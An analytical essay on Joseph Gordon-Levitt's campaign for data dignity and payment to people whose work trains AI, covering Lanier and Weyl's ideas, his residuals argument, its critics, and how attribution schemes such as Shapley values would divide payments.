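# Joseph Gordon-Levitt on data dignity and paying the people whose work trains AI

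## Data dignity and how Gordon-Levitt came to advocate it

Joseph Gordon-Levitt is an American actor and filmmaker known for *500 Days of Summer*, *Inception* and *Looper*. He also co-founded HitRecord, an online community whose members make films, music and books together. Since July 2023 he has campaigned on generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video by following statistical patterns found in existing examples. He argues that the companies that build it should ask permission from the people who made those examples and keep paying them for as long as the software earns money. He takes much of this from data dignity, an idea that the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist E. Glen Weyl developed during the 2010s. They hold that people should receive credit and income for the data they create and have bargaining power over it.

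### HitRecord, *Snowden* and a change of mind

HitRecord started in the mid-2000s as a website and became a production company in 2010. Members could build on each other's contributions. One might post a few lines of a story, another might illustrate them, and someone else might record a voice or write a score. A short film could have many contributors, most of whom had never met. The company credited the people whose material was used in the finished work, and in its early years it promised them half of any profits. Staff proposed how to divide that half, and members could comment on the proposal before the money was paid.

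At HitRecord, Gordon-Levitt had already run a small version of the kind of system he now wants from AI companies, and he discussed both on the podcast Win-Win with Liv Boeree in 2023. HitRecord's task was easier, though, because members uploaded their own work under their own names, so the staff knew who had made each piece. There were also few enough pieces for a person to look through them and judge which had mattered most.

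By his own account, Gordon-Levitt was as optimistic about social media in 2010 as a person could be. In a *Hollywood Reporter* conversation at the 2026 Sundance film festival, he traced his change of mind to Lanier's *Who Owns the Future?* (2013). He read it while playing Edward Snowden, the contractor who disclosed mass surveillance by American intelligence agencies, in Oliver Stone's *Snowden*. Lanier had added an introduction about the disclosures to a later printing. Gordon-Levitt now says he was first struck by Lanier's account of the advertising business, in which a company gives its product away, does whatever keeps users looking at it, and charges advertisers for the chance to manipulate them. He mentions the proposal to pay people for their data second. He campaigned mainly on payment in 2023, but since 2025 he has relied increasingly on the criticism of the advertising business.

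### What Lanier and Weyl proposed

In 2013, Lanier was criticising digital networks in general. He compared Kodak, which employed more than 140,000 people at its height, with Instagram, which had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars. He argued that Instagram was valuable because millions of people posted pictures there, and that none of them was on the payroll. Knowledge at Wharton summarised his fear that a few companies and individuals would grow very rich while the economy as a whole shrank, and with it jobs, the middle classes and what Lanier terms "economic dignity".

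Under Lanier's remedy, software would record where each piece of information came from, and whoever made it would receive a tiny payment each time somebody used it. Reason's review of the book gave the example of a person who makes a small edit to a Wikipedia article and collects a "nanopayment" from each reader who benefits. People would have to pay for services they now get free. In return they would earn what Lanier called "royalties on tens of thousands of little contributions made over a lifetime".

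A lone user has no leverage over the price a company with a billion users pays for data, and the two texts of 2018 deal mostly with that problem. In "Should We Treat Data as Labor?", Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Weyl, Lanier and two colleagues observed that the digital economy treats user data as capital that companies create by watching willing users. They proposed treating it at least partly as labour. Capital belongs to whoever accumulated it, but if data is labour, the users who produce it can expect a wage, and a decent wage gives them a reason to do the job well. They argued that data fetches nothing at present because a handful of dominant firms do nearly all the buying and benefit from everyone's belief that data is free. Economists call this kind of buying power monopsony, and workers who face it have usually organised.

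Lanier and Weyl described what such an organisation might look like in *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society*, published in Harvard Business Review and dated 26 September 2018 on Jaron Lanier's website. They called it a mediator of individual data, or MID. *The Bold Idea Behind Data Dignity*, from the consultancy blog Xische, describes a MID as larger than an individual and smaller than a nation, rather like a union. People would join one, and it would handle requests for their data and pass on the payments. Someone who preferred free Instagram to being paid could choose that, provided she could first see what the company had collected about her and how it used it.

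All of this predates the generative AI boom, but the way models are trained helps explain why the idea carried over. A developer first gathers training data, the human-made works and records from which the model's patterns will come. For a large text model, this includes a good part of the public web and a great many books. Software cuts the text into small units called tokens. The model starts as a huge set of random numbers. Given the beginning of a passage, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training program compares that output with the token the human writer actually used and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable next time. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a model that can write fluent text. Image generators commonly learn in a related way, in which the program adds random noise to a picture and the model has to restore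 it. Developers then train further, for instance on people's ratings of the model's answers.

Each work used in training slightly changes many of the numbers in a model, and other works change the same numbers, so no number can be traced to a single book. A model can sometimes reproduce a passage word for word, but usually nobody can inspect the model and tell whose work contributed to a given sentence.

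Lanier addressed this in "There Is No A.I.", an April 2023 essay in *The New Yorker*. He wanted readers to see the model as a collaboration among the people whose work went into it, rather than as a creature. UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), a recorded talk on the essay, describes this as an inversion of figure and ground. An explanation of what a model did would centre on the people whose inputs had most influenced the result. Lanier's example was a request for an animated film about the user's children in an oil-painted world of talking cats. A calculation might find that particular painters, cat portraitists, voice actors and writers had been essential to the film. They would get acknowledgement and "might even get paid".

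That calculation requires both data provenance and attribution. Provenance is a record of where a piece of training data came from and who made it. Attribution is an estimate of how much each piece contributed to a particular output. A company could keep perfect provenance records and still not know how to do the attribution. Lanier blamed the lack of provenance partly on the early Web, whose designers didn't keep track of where bits came from. He also conceded, in a passage the novelist Arnon Grunberg copied onto his blog, that "the technical challenges of data dignity are real".

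### Neither privacy nor property

Other people use the phrase more loosely. In a 2022 Fortune commentary, the founders of a group called EthicalTech describe data dignity as the idea that "we deserve more control over the use of our personal data". This is close to privacy, the power to withhold information, which would not by itself get anyone paid. Lanier and Weyl are mainly interested in what happens after people share their information. In their view, a novelist who has already made her book public still has a claim when a company trains a model on it.

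Data dignity also differs from individual ownership of data, though the two are easily confused. RadicalxChange, the foundation Weyl started, regards private property as the wrong model, most notably because it leads to a race to the bottom. Much data concerns several people. Two people hold the same correspondence, and siblings share much of their genome, so if one of them is going to sell, the other may as well sell first and for less. Creative work has a similar problem. A developer needs many crime novels but hardly ever a specific one, so an author who holds out alone costs the developer almost nothing and can't charge much. Advocates of data dignity therefore insist on bargaining in groups. Noema's *A View Of The Future Of Our Data*, an essay written as if looking back from a future in which data dignity has won, describes "data coalitions" with millions of members, who vote on the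 terms and can leave for a rival coalition if they dislike them.

Gordon-Levitt is not strict about this distinction. In a talk at the technology conference Web Summit, he accepted the premise that our digital selves should belong to us, and compared making things on the big platforms to building a dream house on rented land. This property language suits an actor who wants to stop a studio from copying his face, but it doesn't by itself give anyone the collective strength that Lanier and Weyl thought necessary.

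### The op-ed of July 2023

In American film and television, residuals are payments that actors, writers and directors receive when a production is reused, for example when a channel reruns it or a streaming service picks it up. The studio normally owns the film, and the right to residuals comes from contracts that the unions negotiated. Residuals can pay a working actor's rent between jobs, but streaming had shrunk them. The Markup (2023) reported that the 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America who went on strike in May 2023 wanted better residuals and an assurance about AI. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, joined them on strike in July.

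Later that month, *The Washington Post* published Gordon-Levitt's op-ed, which Internet Governance Forum's *Mr. Joseph Gordon-Levitt* lists under the title "If artificial intelligence uses your work, it should pay you". Uproxx's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Is Demanding That The AI Companies Pay Residuals* reprinted passages that begin with the Wizard of Oz telling his visitors to ignore the man behind the curtain. Gordon-Levitt wrote that AI's curtain hides the cost of the human labour that produced the training data. He argued that a generative model can't produce anything until it has been trained on enormous amounts of this data, and that the people who made the data "deserve residuals".

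He then asked readers to imagine an AI program that makes a complete feature film at the click of a button, which some people in the industry expected fairly soon. Building it would take a "bazillion" past films. Fox News quotes him as saying that the people who made those films would therefore deserve "a substantial piece" of any revenue the program brought in. He extended the principle to doctors, engineers and nearly everyone else who works at a screen. AI could not yet replace them, he wrote, but that could change before long. Because the workers it threatens also produced its data, residuals could bring them some economic relief.

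That last step combines two reasons for paying people, that their work helped train the AI and that the AI may take their jobs, but both reasons don't always apply to the same person. Gordon-Levitt's residuals would go to a retired cinematographer whose forty films contributed a great deal and who has no job to lose, but not to a 22-year-old actor who may lose a career to the technology without having contributed any work to it.

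Gordon-Levitt argued that "residuals from AI training data should be made mandatory", with intellectual-property law amended so that the money reached the right people. He wanted lawmakers to do this because neither technology companies nor studios had an incentive to. Somebody would have to track every piece of training data through to the outputs, then set up a way to pay billions of people, down to "microcents". He admitted that this "would require technology that doesn't exist yet", along with new policy from governments whose record on regulating technology did not inspire confidence.

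He gave a plainer version on the television programme *Morning Joe*, as TheWrap reported. He said that if an AI was trained on your work and makes money, "you should get a piece of that money". He said he worried less about his own livelihood than about camera operators and sound mixers, and that the federal government would have to fix this because a single union in a single industry couldn't.

He was stretching the word "residual". Under Hollywood's contracts, crew members don't generally get residual cheques of their own; money from reuse goes into their union's pension and health plans. A Hollywood residual goes to a known person for a known production on terms both sides signed beforehand, whereas AI residuals would go to strangers who had signed nothing, in proportions no one could yet calculate. *Almost Everything’s Residual, But Not Everyone Is Owed Residuals*, from the libertarian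 Garrison Center, rejected the op-ed's conclusion outright. The analogy with residuals cannot settle whether contributors are owed anything without a contract, because in Hollywood the contract creates the debt.

In the reprinted passages, Gordon-Levitt argues in terms of residuals, but his reasoning is recognisably Lanier's. Lanier had imagined tracing the painters and voice actors behind a made-to-order cartoon. Three months later, Gordon-Levitt imagined paying the film-makers behind a made-to-order feature. He went further than Lanier in one respect, calling in the op-ed for a legal duty to pay every contributor, whereas Lanier had described the most distinctive contributors getting credit and perhaps money.

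Lanier's influence on Gordon-Levitt is well documented. The notes to Gordon-Levitt's August 2023 podcast appearance link to a talk by Lanier, he credits Lanier at length in the Sundance conversation, and Lanier's website has a photograph credited to Gordon-Levitt. His connection with Weyl is thinner and runs mainly through Taiwan, where Gordon-Levitt spoke at the Plurality Summit. "Plurality" is the name that Weyl and Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, gave to their programme for technology that helps people cooperate across their differences.

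### What changed after 2023

His message changed little over the next year and a half. According to the description of *Joseph Gordon-Levitt* (2024), his July 2024 interview on The Great Creators with Guy Raz, he expected AI-made work to "make people laugh, make people cry, and win all the likes and awards". So his case for payment didn't depend on AI being bad at art. That October, at a *Wall Street Journal* event, he called the term "artificial intelligence" a "sleight of hand" that makes people forget the humans who made the data, according to RightsTech's *Meet Hollywood’s AI Doomsayer* (2024).

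Gordon-Levitt began a newsletter, *Joe's Journal*, in early 2025. In a March post he disclosed that his wife, Tasha McCauley, had spent five years on the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. (Celebitchy's *AI companies are saying ‘we don’t have to pay you’* describes her role less precisely, saying she "used to work for OpenAI".) McCauley was one of the directors who voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and she left the board when he returned. Gordon-Levitt therefore had a closer view of the industry than most actors do, though not a neutral one. Also in March 2025, while opposing the AI companies' request to train on copyrighted work without paying, he said he did not want a pause in AI development.

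By the autumn his emphasis had shifted. In September 2025 he made a video for *The New York Times* attacking Meta, the owner of Facebook, over chatbots that offered children what he called "synthetic intimacy". Deseret News (2025) reported him urging Americans not to vote for candidates who took money from the roughly $200 million in new political funds that technology companies had set up to fight AI regulation. Late that year he also called for a halt to work on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until it met safety standards, as TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development* reported. In December, at a conference held by Fortune (2025), he asked why the companies building this technology should "not have to follow any laws".

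Payment did not drop out. On 9 December 2025 Gordon-Levitt published a rough sketch of how consent and compensation could work, and a week later he announced the Creators Coalition on AI. Readers were less interested in the sketch than he was. It drew 154 likes, the fewest of the twelve posts he published between late November and mid-March, while a video on a child-safety bill in Utah drew 9,230. (Most of the others were videos too, which probably explains some of the gap.)

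The coalition does not oppose AI. The A.V. Club's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt, in his new U.N.-appointed role, addresses AI impact* (2026) lists its aims for the entertainment industry as transparency, fair compensation, protections for creative workers and guardrails against deepfakes, which are fabricated likenesses of real people. Ben Affleck, one of the signatories, is among the directors who had used generative AI in their own projects by October 2026. Gordon-Levitt took a similar position at Sundance, where he wanted two ten-year-olds in Nigeria or Mumbai to be able to make films with these tools. "Use the tools, but where's the money flowing?" he asked, and answered that it was flowing to four or five companies. He asked for continuing payments instead of a buyout, which is a single fee with no later share of revenue. He also conceded, as he first had two and a half years earlier, that nobody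 had built the technology to trace outputs back to inputs.

On 17 March 2026 the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations body where governments, companies and campaigners discuss internet policy, appointed Gordon-Levitt its "global advocate for human-centric digital governance". The post is voluntary and public-facing, and gives him no power over any company or government.

His sharpest statement came that September, at *TIME* magazine's annual dinner for influential people in AI. *‘The Law Should Be Shutting Them Down’* (Dodds, 2026) reports him saying that today's companies operate in such a way that "the law should be shutting them down". This is very different from wanting no pause. He objects to how the companies operate, so his objection presumably wouldn't apply to a company that changed its conduct. Even so, the remark fits poorly with the 2023 op-ed, because residuals give contributors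 a stake in the companies' success, and a company that has been shut down has no revenue to share.

He still held to the older argument. On 30 September he answered a question about Tilly Norwood, software that its makers promote as an actress. He replied that Norwood and Donald Duck are both characters created through the work of artists, and that neither is a performer (Lavin, 2026, *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Compares AI Actor Tilly Norwood to Donald Duck*). Ten days later, in an interview recorded on his way to the United Nations, he told people to be concerned about "the people building AI" and not to be scared of an AI (Ray, 2026, *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Sounds the Alarm on AI Models*). Asked what worried him, he objected to reducing his answer to a sound bite, then named the decline of democracy and of human empathy, and companies betting that they will "take over the entire economy".

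## The argument that contributors are owed payment

Gordon-Levitt makes his case in essays, talks and interviews, and he builds it from the same four premises almost every time.

1. Generative models are worthless without human work. He wrote in HITRECORD's *AI companies want to legalize theft*, an essay of March 2025, that the newest AI products "would be worth $0 without everyone's data".
2. People who create value should share the money it earns. His December 2025 sketch, HITRECORD's *If AI businesses use your content or data*, calls this an "intrinsic right of remuneration".
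3. If they get no share, the reward for human skill disappears. In the same sketch he predicts that "the market will stop incentivizing any sort of human ingenuity".
4. All of this holds for "anyone whose work can be delivered digitally", which in the March essay includes architects, engineers, professors and people in finance and logistics.

The first two premises support the claim that contributors have earned a share. The third is a claim about incentives, that people will stop doing good work if nobody pays them for it. Either claim can be true without the other. A painter who died last year may have deserved a share of the revenue from a model's imitations of her work, but paying for them cannot lead her to paint more. And if photographers would quit without pay, that is a reason to pay them even if they have no moral right to the money. Gordon-Levitt argues mostly for the incentive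 claim. In the December sketch he says he would rather not dive into the debate, and assumes that society will come to accept the right to remuneration.

*Unlocking Fair Use in the Generative AI Supply Chain* (2024), a review of the literature, describes the creators' case as Lockean, after John Locke's view that people have a moral right to the fruits of their labour. Locke's standard example was a man who works unclaimed land, where it is fairly clear which fruits are his. A model combines one writer's labour with that of millions of strangers and the engineers who built it. Locke's principle might entitle each of them to a share, but it provides no way to calculate the size of that share.

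### Professors, teenagers and serfs

In the March 2025 essay, Gordon-Levitt imagines a company that gathers lectures that professors have posted publicly online, trains a model on them and charges for conversations with "some kind of professor-bot". He thinks this would be very good because far more people could get a serious education. He only asks whether the company should keep 100% of the revenue while the professors get 0%.

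Hardly anyone will say yes to a question put that way. But rejecting 0% doesn't settle whether the professors should get 40% or 0.01%, and the example makes a large share look natural because it has so few contributors. All of them taught the subject that the bot teaches, and a customer could probably recognise whose explanation she was getting. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) observes that other technologies also raise worries about taking value from unpaid people, but that imitation makes the connection to the original workers more apparent. A more apparent connection doesn't have to mean that the workers are owed more. Software that schedules lorries might depend just as heavily on dispatchers' records, even though customers would never notice the dispatchers' contribution.

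In *Your digital self should belong to you*, the transcript of his November 2025 Web Summit interview, Gordon-Levitt used a second example to answer people who say he is protecting Hollywood. In his example, two 15-year-olds in Mumbai use AI to make a film in a bedroom that looks as good as *The Avengers*. He is all for it, but if the film makes money, he wants some of it to go to the people whose work went into the tools. He then supposes that an AI company runs the teenagers' hit through its own model, sells the output and pays them nothing, in which case newcomers like them need the rule as much as the studios do.

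That is a fair answer to the charge of protectionism, but it also changes who pays. If he splits the film's own earnings, the teenagers owe money too, on top of whatever they paid to use the tool. Camera makers and people who write screenwriting manuals take no cut of the films made with their help, and he would have to explain why a model's contributors are different. The second half of the story has another weakness, which is that one film among many thousands changes a model very little. The teenagers would suffer if customers used the model to churn out imitations of their film, but hardly at all from the training itself.

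In the same interview, Gordon-Levitt compares people on the big platforms today to serfs. Kings once owned the land, and a serf who said that the plot he farmed should be his would have sounded crazy. Gordon-Levitt adds that letting ordinary people own land was not only humane but also gave them a reason to work and made whole societies richer. He therefore uses the comparison to argue about incentives at least as much as about justice.

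The comparison to serfdom works badly for copying. A lord who takes a third of the harvest leaves the serf with two thirds, but a novelist still has her whole novel after a company trains a model on it. She loses something if the model takes her readers, or if she already had a right to a fee, which is what Gordon-Levitt is trying to establish. The comparison works better for power. The law tied serfs to the land, and a user who leaves a platform often has to leave her audience behind, so both the lord and the platform can more or less dictate the terms.

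### How much an indispensable input earns

Even if a model would be worthless without training data, it would be equally worthless without chips, electricity or engineers. If being indispensable entitled each of these to the full revenue, the company would owe several times what it earns. The first premise therefore gives contributors as a group at most some claim to payment, and does not establish how much they are owed.

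The argument is even weaker for any single contributor. Economists distinguish an input's total value from its marginal value, which is the difference that one more or one fewer unit makes. For a single novel among millions, that difference is close to zero. Gordon-Levitt partly accepts this, writing in the HITRECORD sketch that if every piece of training data earned the same, each payment would be tiny. If a company set aside $5 billion a year for a billion contributors, for instance, each would get $5. He wants to rank contributions so that the important ones earn more, which would help a distinctive artist but leave everyone else with less than $5.

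Schneier on Security's *The AI Dividend* starts from nearly the same premise and reaches the opposite conclusion. The essay argues that generative AI needs a wide variety of data, so everyone is valuable, not just those who write professionally or well. It proposes that large technology companies pay into a fund that pays Americans. It opposes paying people by the amount they produce, which it says would only encourage them to create "endless drivel". The plan is coherent, but it gives up on paying people what they individually deserve, since an American who has never posted a word would get a dividend and a Canadian novelist would not.

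The copyright blog Copyhype compares authors with the other suppliers AI companies rely on. It says nobody questions that engineers should get salaries or that chip makers and power companies can charge for what they supply, and asks why authors should be an exception. But those suppliers get paid because they can refuse to supply, not because they are indispensable. A data centre also needs air, which is free. Copyhype itself frames the issue as whether authors are entitled to negotiate, which is more about consent than about who created the value.

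In *Creative Labor and Platform Capitalism*, Tang (2026), a law professor at UCLA, defines "labor" as activity in which one side has far more bargaining power, so that governments need to step in. She deliberately avoids arguing that hard work deserves pay. Hollywood guild members and comic-book illustrators hand over all ownership of their work in exchange for payment, and people who make their living on YouTube depend on algorithms they can't inspect. She concludes that they need rules resembling labour law more than further property rights. This would support Gordon-Levitt's call for collective bargaining without anyone having to calculate who created what, but it fits less well with his talk of owning a digital self.

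### Remixing and learning

When asked at Web Summit where inspiration ends and exploitation begins, Gordon-Levitt said he was a big fan of remixing. He considered the remixing at HitRecord fair because contributors got credit and a share of any money. He doesn't mind other people using his work, but he thinks anyone who makes money from it should share the proceeds.

His line therefore depends on revenue, not on how much the remixer took or how original the result is. Artists don't hold one another to such a strict rule. A crime novelist who learned dialogue from Elmore Leonard and plotting from Agatha Christie keeps all her royalties, but she would owe both estates under a literal reading of Gordon-Levitt's rule. HitRecord could apply the rule because its members had agreed to it, and their consent probably did as much as the revenue sharing to make the arrangement fair.

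Thomas Knapp had already made this objection in his 2023 reply for the Garrison Center. Drivers don't pay the estate of whoever invented the wheel, he wrote, and Hollywood's screenwriters would owe large sums if Shakespeare's estate collected residuals. He added that Gordon-Levitt himself must have learned from many teachers, friends and loved ones, and owes almost none of them money. In Knapp's view, residuals come from union contracts and imply no general principle about learning. He thought that neither an actor nor an AI owes anything for learning from great performances.

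Some of these examples are too easy. Shakespeare's plays are not under copyright, most living teachers draw salaries, and when a young actor studies a great performance, somebody has usually bought a ticket. So people often do pay to learn, but they pay once and owe no share of what they earn afterwards. If human learning is the right comparison, an AI company should perhaps buy a copy of every book it uses, which is more than Knapp would ask and far less than Gordon-Levitt wants.

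Gordon-Levitt rejects the comparison. In the March 2025 HITRECORD essay he said he could write a whole post about why it is wrong to liken data processing to human learning, then put "philosophy aside" and moved on to jobs. In September 2026 he came nearer to giving a reason. AI is not a person, he said in a clip that Lavin reported, but "an algorithmic recombination of human inputs". (He has also discussed AI and copyright with the policy writer Matthew Yglesias, in Slow Boring's *Matt and Joseph Gordon-Levitt on AI and copyright*, though the full recording and transcript are only for paying subscribers.)

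This doesn't explain why the difference should affect what anyone owes. Imagine a human tutor who watches all the recorded lectures in his first example and then charges pupils for lessons. Few people would think she owes the lecturers a share, so why would the company behind a professor-bot owe one? How a brain or a computer stores the material seems irrelevant. A better answer is that people value the freedom to learn for the learner's sake. The tutor's own life goes better for what she knows, and others will learn from her in turn. When software does the learning, the company that owns it collects the benefit. Scale also matters, because a tutor might teach thirty pupils a week, but the bot can teach everybody at once, and the lecturers could lose their audience.

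If payment is owed because of ownership, the company owes the professors something even when none of them loses a pupil. If it is owed because of scale, the company owes them only when they lose pupils, and it would make more sense to measure their losses than their contributions. *Involuntary Credit* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a scheme based on losses, proposed by the economist Joshua Gans. Companies could train models without negotiating permission for each work, and creators whose commercial losses passed a threshold would receive compensation. Brinsa objects that calculating lost profits requires a comparison with a hypothetical world. The scheme would also give nothing to retired contributors who have no income to lose.

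### Is all the intelligence human?

Gordon-Levitt often goes further than his first premise. At Web Summit, he said there was "no actual intelligence inside these models other than the human intelligence" of the people behind the data. At Sundance, he endorsed Divya Siddarth's suggestion to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "collective intelligence".

This is roughly right about where a model gets its first abilities, but it is wrong if it means that a model can only rearrange what people have put in. Developers also train the models of late 2026 by trial and error on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematical proofs and computer programs. The model itself writes many attempts at a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and the training software makes whatever the model did in the successful attempts more probable. Such models have proved mathematical results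 that nobody had proved before, so they cannot have found the proofs in their training data. People did supply the mathematics that the models learned first, the checking program and many of the practice problems.

Contributors could be owed payment even if a model does a good deal of its own thinking, just as a baker has to pay for flour however much skill goes into the bread. Gordon-Levitt would be safer not denying that models do some of their own thinking, because that makes the contributors' claim depend on a dispute about machine intelligence that he may well lose. But the more of a model's ability comes from trial and error, the less of its revenue contributors can plausibly trace to their own work, and so the less they could ask for. This will vary by field, because a computer can check a proof but can't reliably check whether a scene is funny. Film-makers may therefore matter to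 developers for longer than mathematicians do.

### Would people stop creating?

There is some evidence on the third premise, which is a prediction. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (2024) examined Unsplash, a site where photographers give away pictures under a permissive licence, after the release of a dataset for commercial AI that covered about 5% of its contributors. Over three years, the release reduced the flow of new pictures by 2% and their variety by 4%. These declines are far from the end of human ingenuity, though the 2% fall is less trivial than it looks because the dataset covered so few contributors. But these photographers were already working for free, so the result is weak evidence about people who need the income.

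So far, the evidence on how unpaid use affects creators' incentives comes mostly from economic models. *Market Design for AI* (2026) treats creators and an AI firm as players who move in turn, and finds that creators have less reason to invest in the quality of their work when the firm can take it freely. Because the firm prefers representative data, the most original creators lose more of their incentive than those who follow common trends. If the model is right, Gordon-Levitt has reason to worry about ingenuity in particular.

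AI companies may have their own reason to pay contributors. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) points to model collapse, in which models get worse after training on other models' output, and argues for continuing to promote human work and paying for what it adds to future training data. This argument supports paying for new work, but it gives companies no reason to pay writers whose books they have already used. It is also weaker in fields such as mathematics, where a program can check a model's attempts and discard the bad ones.

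Payment might also fail to protect the work itself. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, modelled a platform that sells the work of two creators, one better than the other, alongside an AI trained on both. They assume, much as Gordon-Levitt does, that the platform's AI could not earn money without the creators' work. Each creator has a fixed cost of staying on the platform and receives a share $\alpha$ of her own sales. If she sells $D$ items at price $P$, she earns

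$$\alpha D P.$$

If her sales fall to zero she earns nothing, so she leaves and takes her training data with her. To prevent this, the platform keeps $P$ low enough for even the weaker creator to go on selling. Now suppose that the platform must also share its AI revenue, $R$, equally between the two. Each earns

$$\alpha\left(D P + \tfrac{R}{2}\right),$$

and the weaker one can afford to stay when $D$ is zero. The platform no longer needs to protect her sales. It raises $P$, her customers switch to the AI, and she remains only as a supplier of training data. As the AI improves, the other creator's customers go the same way.

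Payment leaves both creators with more money and consumers worse off. In this model, then, payment preserves the creators' income but speeds up the loss of their audience, so whether it saves the "reward for human skill" depends on whether that reward means income or an audience. Luo and colleagues hold the quality of each creator's work fixed, so their model can't be used to test whether payment would make people work harder or better, as Gordon-Levitt expects. Their result also depends on creators being able to withdraw their data, which is difficult once a company has copied it from the open web.

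His fourth premise extends the argument to people whose position is rather different from film-makers'. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) reports interviews with creative workers, all of whom wanted compensation if AI trained on their work. But they distinguished work made for an employer from personal projects, for which payment might not fully remove the feeling that the use was unethical. Some didn't want credit, because they couldn't control what users would make with the model. Engineers and people in logistics do most of their work for an employer, who normally owns it. If the money goes to whoever owns the training data, an engineer's firm will be paid for her drawings and she may receive nothing. Most American engineers also lack a union like the one that won residuals for film actors.

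## Consent, attribution and payment: how the scheme would work

In his December 2025 sketch, Gordon-Levitt sets four conditions that an AI company should have to meet before it trains a model on anyone's work, then describes how to divide the money. He calls the sketch rough and invites disagreement.

### Consent, controls, compensation and enforcement

A company could train on a work only if its maker had opted in beforehand. Gordon-Levitt adds in the HITRECORD text that dominant platforms should not be allowed to punish users who refuse. A reader commented on the text that companies hide such permissions in menus, under names nobody understands.

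A company can only ask permission if it knows whom to ask. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, traced nearly 4,000 public datasets back to their sources by hand. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, yet over 80% of the source material came with restrictions on commercial use. Dataset compilers repackage one another's collections and often lose the original terms. A developer could therefore obey the licence on a dataset and still go against the wishes of most of the people whose work is in it. An opt-in rule would make material with no traceable maker unusable, including a good deal of the older web.

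Contributors could also set a time limit or refuse to let their work help generate, for instance, pornography or political advertising. Such refusals are hard to honour after training, which blends everyone's work together. A company can stop its model from writing political adverts for anybody, but it can't easily remove one novelist's influence from the adverts the model writes. It would probably have to offer a few standard sets of terms and train a separate model for each. Time limits are more manageable because companies replace their models often, so a permission could end when the model is replaced.

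For compensation, Gordon-Levitt wants continuing payments, prices that people set for themselves, and room for guilds and coalitions to bargain. Individual prices don't fit well with the rest of the sketch, because if contributors divide a fixed share of revenue according to a ranking, they have no price to set. He may mean a minimum price below which people would withhold their work, or that guilds would negotiate the size of the share.

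Finally, Gordon-Levitt wants outside audits, agencies to enforce people's rights, and penalties that cost substantially more than compliance. The penalties might need to be very large, because if auditors catch one violation in ten, a company still gains on average by cheating unless the fine is at least ten times what it saved. AB 412, a California bill on disclosing copyrighted training material, has a narrower aim.

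Opt-in rules could also favour large owners. A developer that needs a hundred million documents would much rather sign one contract with a studio than track down a hundred million people, and only the richest developers could afford many such contracts. Gordon-Levitt's provision for guilds reasonably addresses this concern for writers and artists who own their work, but not for the many who don't.

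### From one output to a payment

Each time a model generated an output, the company would determine how much revenue that output brought in and put part of it into a payment pool. It would then rank the training data by importance to the output and pay the largest shares to the people whose work ranked highest. Gordon-Levitt doesn't specify how much of the revenue should go into the pool, but he offers YouTube as a benchmark, since it pays creators roughly half of its advertising revenue.

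YouTube can pay contributors much more easily because it knows what the adverts on each video earned and whose account uploaded it. An AI company often doesn't know what an output earned. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and gets 400 answers has paid an average of 5 cents for each, but one may have saved her an accountant's fee while another was of little value. Answers to free users earn nothing, however much they draw on somebody's work. Advertising gives a more exact figure, and at Web Summit Gordon-Levitt spoke of sharing the advertising revenue from each output, which would give contributors a stake in the business model he most dislikes.

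His other comparison is with ASCAP, the American society that licenses public performances of songs and pays the songwriters and publishers. He mentions it only as an example of an enforcement agency, and the comparison works there because one body can negotiate, audit and sue on behalf of thousands of people who couldn't afford to do so alone. The comparison fails for dividing the money, because an AI company can't list the works that contributed to a generated paragraph the way a radio station can list the songs it played.

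An illustrative example shows how much difference the ranking makes. Suppose an output earns 5 cents and half of this goes into the pool. If the company splits the pool equally among 100 million documents, each document earns

$$\frac{\$0.025}{100{,}000{,}000} = \$0.00000000025.$$

If 40% of the pool goes to the ten top-ranked inputs instead, that is one cent, or a tenth of a cent for each. If the system credits one professor's lectures with 1% of the pool across a million outputs, she earns $250 of the $25,000 total.

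She would need 100 million such outputs a year to make $25,000. A popular chatbot produces far more than that, but hardly any lecturer will account for 1% of what it writes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the "individual work of most creators isn't valuable enough for it to matter", a remark that the researcher Nick Vincent examined in his newsletter on data and bargaining power. Guilds could bargain for more and save on bank charges by holding small sums until they add up, but each member's share would still be small. The scheme could pay distinctive contributors a useful royalty, but it would not provide an income for the billions of people Gordon-Levitt had in mind in 2023.

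Another objection is that some AI companies have no profits to share. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) described OpenAI as trying frantically to turn a profit "or at least lose less money". Gordon-Levitt can answer that he wants a share of revenue, and that losses don't excuse a company from paying for people's work any more than they excuse it from paying for electricity. This is right in principle, but half of revenue is a lot. A company that takes in $10 and spends $14 loses $4 now and would lose $9 under the scheme, unless it raised prices or cut costs.

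### Dividing credit for a shared answer

The natural way to measure an input's importance is to remove it, train the model again and see what changes, a method called leave-one-out. Suppose a model can answer a question because it trained on two articles, either of which would have been enough. Removing either article alone changes nothing, because the other is still there. Leave-one-out therefore gives both articles a score of zero, even though the model couldn't have answered without at least one of them.

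The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, avoids this result. Imagine adding the inputs one at a time in a random order and recording how much each one improves the result when it arrives. An input's Shapley value is its average improvement over all possible orders. For a set $N$ of $n$ inputs, where $v(S)$ is the value of a model trained on the subset $S$, input $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

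If two articles are interchangeable, the one added first supplies the answer and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the possible orders, so each gets half the credit.

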